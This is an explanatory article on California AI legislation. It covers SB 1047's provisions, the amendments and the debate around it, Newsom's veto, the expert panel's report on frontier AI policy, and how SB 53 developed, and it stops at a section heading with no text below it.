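# How failed comprehensive AI bills get broken into narrower successor laws

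## What was in California's broad AI safety bill, and why was it vetoed?

Lawmakers who set out to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have often begun with one comprehensive bill that covers many risks and uses several legal tools. Few of these bills have become law in the form their sponsors wanted. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one, and another passed one chamber of Connecticut's legislature but died in the other. New York's governor signed one only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Colorado enacted a broad law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Lawmakers often then make a second, narrower attempt that keeps some parts of the first.

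A later law counts as the successor of a failed or replaced bill if it covers the same subject and has a concrete link to it. Reused text is the strongest link. A shared author is also good evidence, as is an open statement by the people involved, though politicians have reasons to exaggerate or downplay a connection. Similarity alone is weak evidence because legislators in different states often borrow from one another. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is clearly the successor of the bill Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and his office described SB 53 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* as a measure on safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, all of which the earlier bill also covered.

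That earlier bill was Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. It contained nearly every tool that later laws kept, dropped or revived, so it is useful for defining them.

Transparency rules require a company to publish or file information, such as its plan for managing risk. Incident reporting requires it to tell the government when something goes wrong. Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing workers who report dangers or violations, and often gives those workers a channel for doing so. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the company follows the law or its own plan. Duties before release go beyond disclosure and require the company to test a model, add safeguards or hold the model back. Liability is legal responsibility to pay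 for harm caused, so it does not include a fine for failing to publish a document.

### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to the governor, applied to "covered models", roughly what later laws call frontier models. A model qualified if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on additional data, counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the computing thresholds every year by regulation, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

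These thresholds excluded nearly everyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), reviewing an earlier draft in June, said the bill targeted models so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

The bill's safety duties centered on "critical harm". The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. A third category was harm on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The legislature did not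 specify a number for "mass casualties".

The bill excluded harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm that occurred when a covered model worked alongside other software without materially contributing to the damage.

### What developers had to do

Many of the bill's requirements applied before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down. The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, so it didn't cover copies that other people had already downloaded. The Assembly committee stressed this limit to reassure open-source programmers, some of whom feared a built-in kill switch.

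The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of what later laws call a safety framework. The company could choose its methods, but the bill was fairly specific about the protocol's contents. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for changes people might make to the model after training, and its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following them. The company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

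The bill required developers, before using a model, to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Its heaviest requirement barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. The ban also covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, including a company's own commercial use of an unreleased model.

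The bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, assessed the company's compliance and internal controls, and signed a report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, pointed out in a letter to Newsom that the developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, including an estimate of the risk that the company's own protocol would not be enough.

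Incident reports were due at the attorney general's office within 72 hours. The clock started when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had happened. Four kinds of event counted, provided that they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does)
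- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm

Nobody had to be hurt for the duty to apply.

The bill's broad whistleblower rules would have barred developers from stopping or punishing workers who went to the attorney general or the labor commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Workers reporting such a risk would have been protected even if the model was not covered by the bill and the company was breaking no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers on critical risk would have had the same protection as employees. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. The Assembly committee's analysis opened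 with a quotation from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former OpenAI employees had released two weeks before the hearing.

The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut off those customers' resources.

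### What the state would do, and whether liability was strict

The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency to approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have chosen five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

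CalCompute, the public computing cluster, had little to do with the safety rules. It was meant to give researchers and startups cheap access to computing power, and to be housed within the University of California if possible. The bill itself would only have created a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2026, and even that depended on funding in a later budget.

The bill put the attorney general in charge of enforcement. Injured members of the public had no general right to sue under it, although workers could ask a court for an order against retaliation. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered,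 those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. The bill voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

The bill's main safety duty was reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and the attorney general had to prove a violation. The legislature listed what a court should weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Some summaries call the bill's standard strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does however careful it was, but the text does not support that. Harm alone was not enough for liability, though the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin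 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm.

The bar on release comes closest to strict liability. It depended on the risk itself, not on how diligent the developer had been, so a careful company could in principle have broken it by misjudging a model. But deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" is much like deciding a negligence case, so the difference is probably small. Anthropic, which would have been subject to the rule, read the bill as clarifying existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. On its reading, developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and how much would depend on the quality of their protocols.

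### The August amendments

Wiener had already amended the bill repeatedly when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11 to 3 on August 15, 2024, with the largest package of changes yet. Calvin describes each change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. (In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill that a legislator writes.) Most of the differences between the June draft and the final text date from that day.

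| | Draft of June 2024 | Text sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | For any violation; up to 10 percent of development cost, excluding labor | Only after harm or imminent threat; up to 10 percent of computing cost |
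| Safety protocol | Sent to the Division | Redacted copy published; full copy open to the attorney general |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Annual audit with a published report, from 2026 |
| Fine-tuning by others | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| Court orders | Deletion of a model named as a remedy | Ordinary injunctions |
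| Prices | Uniform public price list for access | No rule |

The change of standard from assurance to care mattered most to developers. An assurance is close to a promise about how a large model will behave in every setting, which nobody can make, while care concerns the developer's own conduct. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance filings, and Calvin presented that removal as proof that the bill created no new crime.

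Some requirements became stricter. Once the Division was gone, developers had to show their protocols to the public instead of filing them with a regulator. Rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misreported faced their own penalties.

### Who stood where

The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May. After the amendments, the Assembly approved the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. But Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly on the evening of the vote, and Wiener's press release gave 29 to 9 in the Senate. The totals probably differ because California legislators can add their votes after the first roll call.

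In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company had asked for amendments in July and judged that it got about half of them. It valued the duty to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, because nothing in existing practice stopped a company from misdescribing its own safety work. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for incident reports, and whistleblower rules that it considered open to abuse. It also warned that transparency alone could leave companies free to declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. To address this, it suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

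OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed the bill the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the expertise on them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. It said states could usefully legislate on narrower issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI also warned that companies and engineers would leave California, but a company that left and kept selling to Californians would probably have remained subject to the bill, which defined developers by what they trained rather than where they had offices.

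Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, Reuters reported in ThePrint, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed it since at least June.

The fight was unusual because members of Newsom's own party in Congress opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but now felt obliged to (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and seven other California Democrats then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, another critic (*Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*,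 copy on Longterm Wiki). In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI were now obstructing a state that was trying to act.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Senator Scott Wiener's office described as the two most cited AI researchers of all time in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth". Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, publicly but reluctantly endorsed the bill in late August, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. The split did not follow the usual line between business and its critics, since two of the best-known AI developers took opposite positions on a bill that would have regulated both.

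### The veto message, argument by argument

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Earlier that month, he had said at a software conference that it would "have a chilling effect on the industry" (TheWrap, *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*). In his veto message, however, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, although the veto was the result OpenAI wanted. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by his office the same day, Senator Scott Wiener said he was glad the governor agreed that the risks were real and that the state had a role.

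Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by computing power and cost, when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about the coverage, because the $100 million floor was fixed and no regulator could have extended the main duties to a cheaper but dangerous model. Wiener replied that the veto message contradicted itself by faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made the same complaint at greater length and doubted that Newsom's objection was sincere. The objection does fit poorly with Newsom's worry, in the same sentence, about curtailing innovation, since covering small models would have put startups under the rules.

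Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Wiener did not reply to this directly in his statement, but the text of the bill provides part of an answer. Its duties applied to the company that trained the model, and a business that used the finished model to sort its mail had none. The legislature regulated developers because the harms it had in mind, such as help with a biological weapon, could come from a general-purpose model no matter who used it. Newsom was describing a different kind of law, one that regulates particular uses of AI. Colorado had enacted such a law that May, and it also ran into trouble.

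Newsom also objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener called any such suggestion "patently absurd", since leading AI experts had helped to write the bill. Neither man offered much evidence on the point. Expert support is not a trajectory analysis, but the bill dealt with models that barely existed when the legislature debated it, and demanding data on their harms comes close to waiting, which Newsom had just ruled out. The nearest thing to a forecast in the debate came from Anthropic, which told the governor that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts pointed to a potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

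Newsom's last main point was that a framework has to keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy". Wiener found this contradictory too, because Newsom treated the risks as urgent and then counseled caution. The bill did allow some flexibility, since companies would have written their own protocols and the state would have revisited the computing thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year. Anthropic, which had worried that the bill might be too rigid to keep pace, told Newsom that the August amendments had greatly reduced its concern.

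As an alternative to SB 1047, Newsom pointed to the work of federal standards bodies, risk studies by state agencies, and more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Wiener did not think those bills filled the gap. He said companies building "an extremely powerful technology" still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments rarely worked out well for the public. He also complained that the governor's office could have raised its objections while there was still time to amend SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

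Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate exceeded the 27 needed, but its 48 in the Assembly fell six short of the 54 needed. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in decades, and Wiener did not pursue an override. Newsom had announced a panel of experts along with the veto, and Wiener said he would work with it in the next session.

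## What did the expert panel appointed after the veto recommend?

The panel Newsom announced with his veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. He asked it to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading and what risks they carried (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

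Three academics led the panel: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 in an article in Fortune, and Fortune (2024) later noted that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. Supporters of the bill had a smaller role. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best known, was among 24 experts who reviewed the draft.

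In its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft early in 2025 and a final report by summer. It released the draft on March 18, 2025, and took comments until April 8. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out on June 17. The report does "not argue for or against" any particular bill, and it does not cover AI's effects on jobs and the environment.

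### What counts as evidence

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis", and the panel did not fully provide one. It made no forecasts of its own and based its account of what models could do on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts led by Bengio. Those experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the panel reported their disagreement.

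The panel widened the meaning of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues counted historical comparison, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) alongside observed harm. They pointed out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. That weakens Newsom's objection, since a bill about harms nobody had yet seen could still rest on evidence. The panel did advise lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond that posed by earlier technologies such as search engines. But SB 1047 had a similar limit in its exclusion for readily available information.

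The panel also faced what the international experts called an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless but waiting may leave society unprepared. It proposed "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information lawmakers can use to write later ones. Casper and colleagues (2025) had made much the same case in February in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The panel did not say how much evidence would justify a stricter rule, so a governor could accept its advice and still find the evidence insufficient every year.

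Since the veto, AI companies had reported some evidence that their models could pose serious risks. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning threshold for help with major cyberattacks. The companies disclosed all of this voluntarily, and no general American law required them to.

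### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and oil

The panel called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that policymakers should draw on developers' expertise, since developers know their technology best, but that outsiders should be able to check developers' claims, since developers also have money at stake. It supported this mostly with three historical cases.

The panel concluded from the internet's history that early design choices tend to stick, and that when legislators do nothing, courts step in one case at a time, only after the damage is done. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised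 5 to 10 percent of them. Morris was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became harder to remove as businesses moved online.

Tobacco companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence. The first warning that regulators required on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line, and the companies fought anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence and led to a 1998 settlement that required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The panel inferred from this that disclosure is necessary but insufficient, because a company can distort what it discloses. It also noted that weak federal rules had overridden stronger state ones, a pointed observation in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

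The third historical example is about energy companies. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that third-party assessment could have given companies a reason to behave better. Weil and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, disagreed in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They wrote that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this alone did not change how the companies behaved. They argued that making the companies pay for the damage through a carbon price would have done more. Their argument seems stronger, because by the panel's own account independent academics had reached the same projections as the companies. The panel did not change its sentence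 about third-party assessment.

The panel used pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as positive examples to show that regulated industries can thrive. These examples are less convincing. The panel supported the building code example by noting that homes still "get built every day", which shows only that codes do not stop construction altogether. It also conceded that buildings and pesticides stay within a state's borders more easily than software does.

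Several commenters thought the comparison with the tobacco and oil industries was unfair, since AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The panel kept the examples but said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives.

### Disclosure, outside testing and whistleblowers

Newsom's panel made recommendations on most of SB 1047's main tools, but not on shutdown. Its recommendations matched the bill he had vetoed much more closely on some tools than on others.

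Transparency is the closest match. The panel wanted companies to publish more about how they acquire training data, manage risk, protect model weights and test before release, and about how people use their models afterward. To show how little companies disclosed, it cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani had also helped write. In that index, fourteen major developers scored an average of 47 percent on disclosing risks, 31 percent on safeguards and 15 percent on their models' effects after release.

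SB 1047's published protocols and audit reports would have covered risk, security and testing. The panel went further than the bill in its interest in training data and downstream use. But SB 1047 would also have set a standard of care. Anthropic had warned Newsom that under a rule requiring only disclosure, a company with poor safety practices could comply by describing them accurately.

Companies usually resist disclosure by citing trade secrets and security. The panel replied that AI firms could reveal much more with little or no burden, since rivals already know some of the information and companies produce much of it for internal use. That is plausible, but the panel offered it as a belief ("we strongly believe") and did not measure the burden.

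The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, praised the draft but asked for more precision. It argued that companies should explain how they decide a model is safe enough to release and describe their tests in enough detail for other scientists to repeat them. It also noted that developers often change a model through many small updates, none of which seems to need a new safety report. It therefore suggested reports at regular intervals. The final report does not include such a schedule, but the panel did take up the group's warning about the First Amendment. It added that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure rules when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is modest.

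For outside checks, the panel had mainly independent researchers in mind, who can test a model in large numbers, come from many backgrounds, and have no contract with its developer. SB 1047 had relied instead on auditors hired by the developer. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety testing, and independent researchers who do it anyway risk a ban or a lawsuit. The panel therefore proposed a safe harbor, a legal protection like the one cybersecurity testers have. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in March 2024.

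Bommasani and colleagues recommended much less on audits than the bill Newsom had vetoed would have required. They called third-party assessment "essential" but did not recommend that the law require it. They also did not propose making companies give outsiders access to a model before its release, a gap the Center for Democracy & Technology had pointed out in the draft. They asked only for clarity about how much early access outside testers get and who pays them.

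On whistleblowers, the panel noted that most existing laws protect people who report violations of the law, but that a company can take a dangerous risk without breaking the law. It suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting people who report other risks, perhaps under a "good faith" standard, and set out clear reporting channels. SB 1047 had gone at least this far, and had covered contractors and advisers as well as employees. The panel observed that covering more people would improve accountability but cost more, and it took no position on whom the law should cover.

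In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, another comment from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found a flaw in the draft's example of a risk that whistleblowers should be protected for reporting, which was conduct that broke a company's own policies. If legislators turned that into a condition, a firm could reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies. They recommended the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also asked for a government hotline and a reference to California Labor Code section 1102.5, which already protects private employees who report violations of law. The final chapter kept the company-policy example as an illustration, not a requirement, and left out the hotline and section 1102.5. Omitting section 1102.5 was strange in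 advice to California lawmakers, who needed to know which protections already existed.

### Incident reports and thresholds

The panel referred to what SB 1047 called safety incidents as "adverse events", a term from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report side effects to the government. It recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events, because trivial cases had overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields, and having agencies revise the list as reports come in. It also recommended that agencies share reports with regulators who have relevant expertise.

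The panel recommended compulsory reporting by developers, as SB 1047 had, but for different events. The bill listed warning signs of catastrophe, such as stolen model weights. The panel focused more on harm that had already happened, including harm to property and finances, which could be far more common and far less severe. Unlike the bill, it set no reporting deadline and, as several commenters complained, did not define an adverse event precisely. The panel acknowledged that compliance is often low even where reporting is compulsory, and that somebody has to read the reports. One estimate put the cost of a federal system for cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years.

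The panel partly supported Newsom on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues agreed with him that training compute should not be the only test, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. Developers were also shifting computing power from training to running finished models. Still, a company can estimate its training compute before it starts, and outsiders may be able to verify the figure. The panel concluded that compute may work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, reported that compute might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, but the panel was comparing it only with other measures of cost.

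The panel was even less favorable toward measures of company size, such as headcount. DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had shown that a modest company can build an influential model, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. The law that followed used annual revenue anyway. The panel thought tests of a model's dangerous abilities and data on its actual use were more promising, but did not think either was ready. Above all, it wanted a law that let officials replace a measure as well as update its threshold. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise its computing thresholds but not abandon them.

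The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warned that better algorithms and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could make compute thresholds obsolete. The final report includes both points and is more critical than the draft of laws that rely on compute alone.

### Liability and the other missing duties

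The panel said very little about who should pay when AI causes harm. It said disputes end up in court when legislators have not acted, treated the tobacco lawsuits as a costly result of secrecy, and suggested that companies with verified safety practices might face fewer suits. It added that encouraging insurance might lead markets to value safety.

Weil and Arnold thought insurance could not work alone, since a company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. They argued that liability suits a field full of uncertainty because courts decide what a company owes after the facts are known, based on the harm that actually occurred, so the state does not have to guess in advance which precautions are best. Their case was strongest for extreme risks and for harm to bystanders, who have no contract with the developer to protect them. The panel kept its sentence on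 insurance word for word in the final version, but it did respond to their warning against shielding companies from lawsuits in return for modest transparency. The final version makes clear that its safe harbor is for researchers, not developers.

Six days after the report was published, Stein and Harris (2025) made its silence on liability their main complaint in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*. Harris had been one of the panel's reviewers. They feared that legislators would take the silence as a sign that Newsom would veto any liability bill, and compared commissioning a study to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They were right that the report left out liability, but they described SB 1047 too generously, as a bill that would have let harmed people hold companies to account. Only the attorney general could have sued over most harms.

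Besides leaving out liability, the panel did not recommend a duty to hold back a dangerous model, a shutdown capability, identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, or a new regulator. It did not propose CalCompute either, and when commenters raised researchers' lack of computing power, it treated the subject as outside its scope. It also proposed no penalties, although Newsom's veto message had called for "severe consequences for bad actors", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The claim that the panel recommended what Newsom had vetoed is therefore true of the parts of SB 1047 that produced information, but not of the parts that told companies how safe they had to be.

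### How people received it

This selection pleased some people who had fought over SB 1047. CalMatters, a California news site, reported that Wiener saw a "thoughtful balance" in the draft and was considering which recommendations to add to SB 53, his new bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the panel for helping to avoid duplicate rules by surveying existing law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted specific proposals. Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had co-sponsored AI bills, thought the draft amounted to advice to wait and see.

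Newsom welcomed the final report but did not commit to any bill. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he thanked the experts and contrasted their work with the moratorium in President Trump's spending bill. More than half of California's 2025 legislative session was over by then, so Stein and Harris expected no liability law before 2026. But the state Senate had already passed SB 53 on May 28, as a whistleblower bill that also took steps toward CalCompute, and Wiener still had time to amend it in the Assembly.

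## Which parts of the vetoed bill returned in SB 53?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law brought back published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, most of them in weaker form. It left out the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. The bill included audits until Wiener removed them a week before the Assembly voted.

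### How the bill grew, January to July

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The text the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May did not yet require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

The expert panel published its report on June 17, and on July 8 Wiener added most of what later became law. Large developers would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" (SB 1047's term), publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the new text as an attempt to carry out the panel's recommendations. The bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, also relied on the panel's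 work, and Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill to four of the recommendations in a letter of support. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies used the same report to argue for changes, since the panel had warned against using a company's size to decide who is covered.

The committee then made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It required developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident put lives in imminent danger, because the attorney general's office was not set up to respond quickly. Developers had to disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled, but they did not have to have that ability, which SB 1047 would have required. They also had to report when a model first crossed one of the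 danger thresholds they had set themselves.

The biggest addition was an annual independent audit, starting in 2030, that would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students grading their own exams. It chose 2030 because commenters on the panel's draft had called the auditing industry immature.

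One of the committee's changes helped smaller companies by limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had used that month in its own proposal for transparency rules. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacked the bill for a $100 million threshold on computing cost, but that threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

### The cuts of September 5

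Wiener amended the bill again on September 5 to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a September 11 hearing. The main provisions moved as follows.

| | Text of July 8 | Committee amendments, July 16 | Text of September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
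| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Office that receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

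Less visible changes also reduced what developers had to report or disclose. The July text made theft of a model's weights a reportable incident in itself, while the September text counted it only if someone died or was injured. It also dropped the shutdown disclosure and the requirement to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. The July text had required a developer to say how much access outside testers got before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company put on them, which was close to what the panel had asked for. The September text required only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved.

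The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and trade groups objected that ordinary software can assist in one. The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model as a hacking tool. The damage must also come from a single incident, whereas the July text included a "scheme, or course of conduct".

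Even the bill's statement of purpose became more cautious. In the July version, the legislature found "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but in the final version it found only that "there is concern".

The amendments also made the bill stricter in places. Developers now had to "comply with" their safety frameworks as well as write and implement them. Under the July version's tiered penalties, a company that broke the rules unknowingly and endangered nobody would have owed at most $10,000, and nothing if it fixed a first violation within 30 days. Wiener replaced the tiers with a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. That cut the top penalty by 90 percent, but a minor violation could now in principle cost far more than before. The trade groups responded by asking for a 60-day period to correct mistakes.

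The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The Senate had not voted on any transparency rules in May. The Assembly added them, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

### What the law requires

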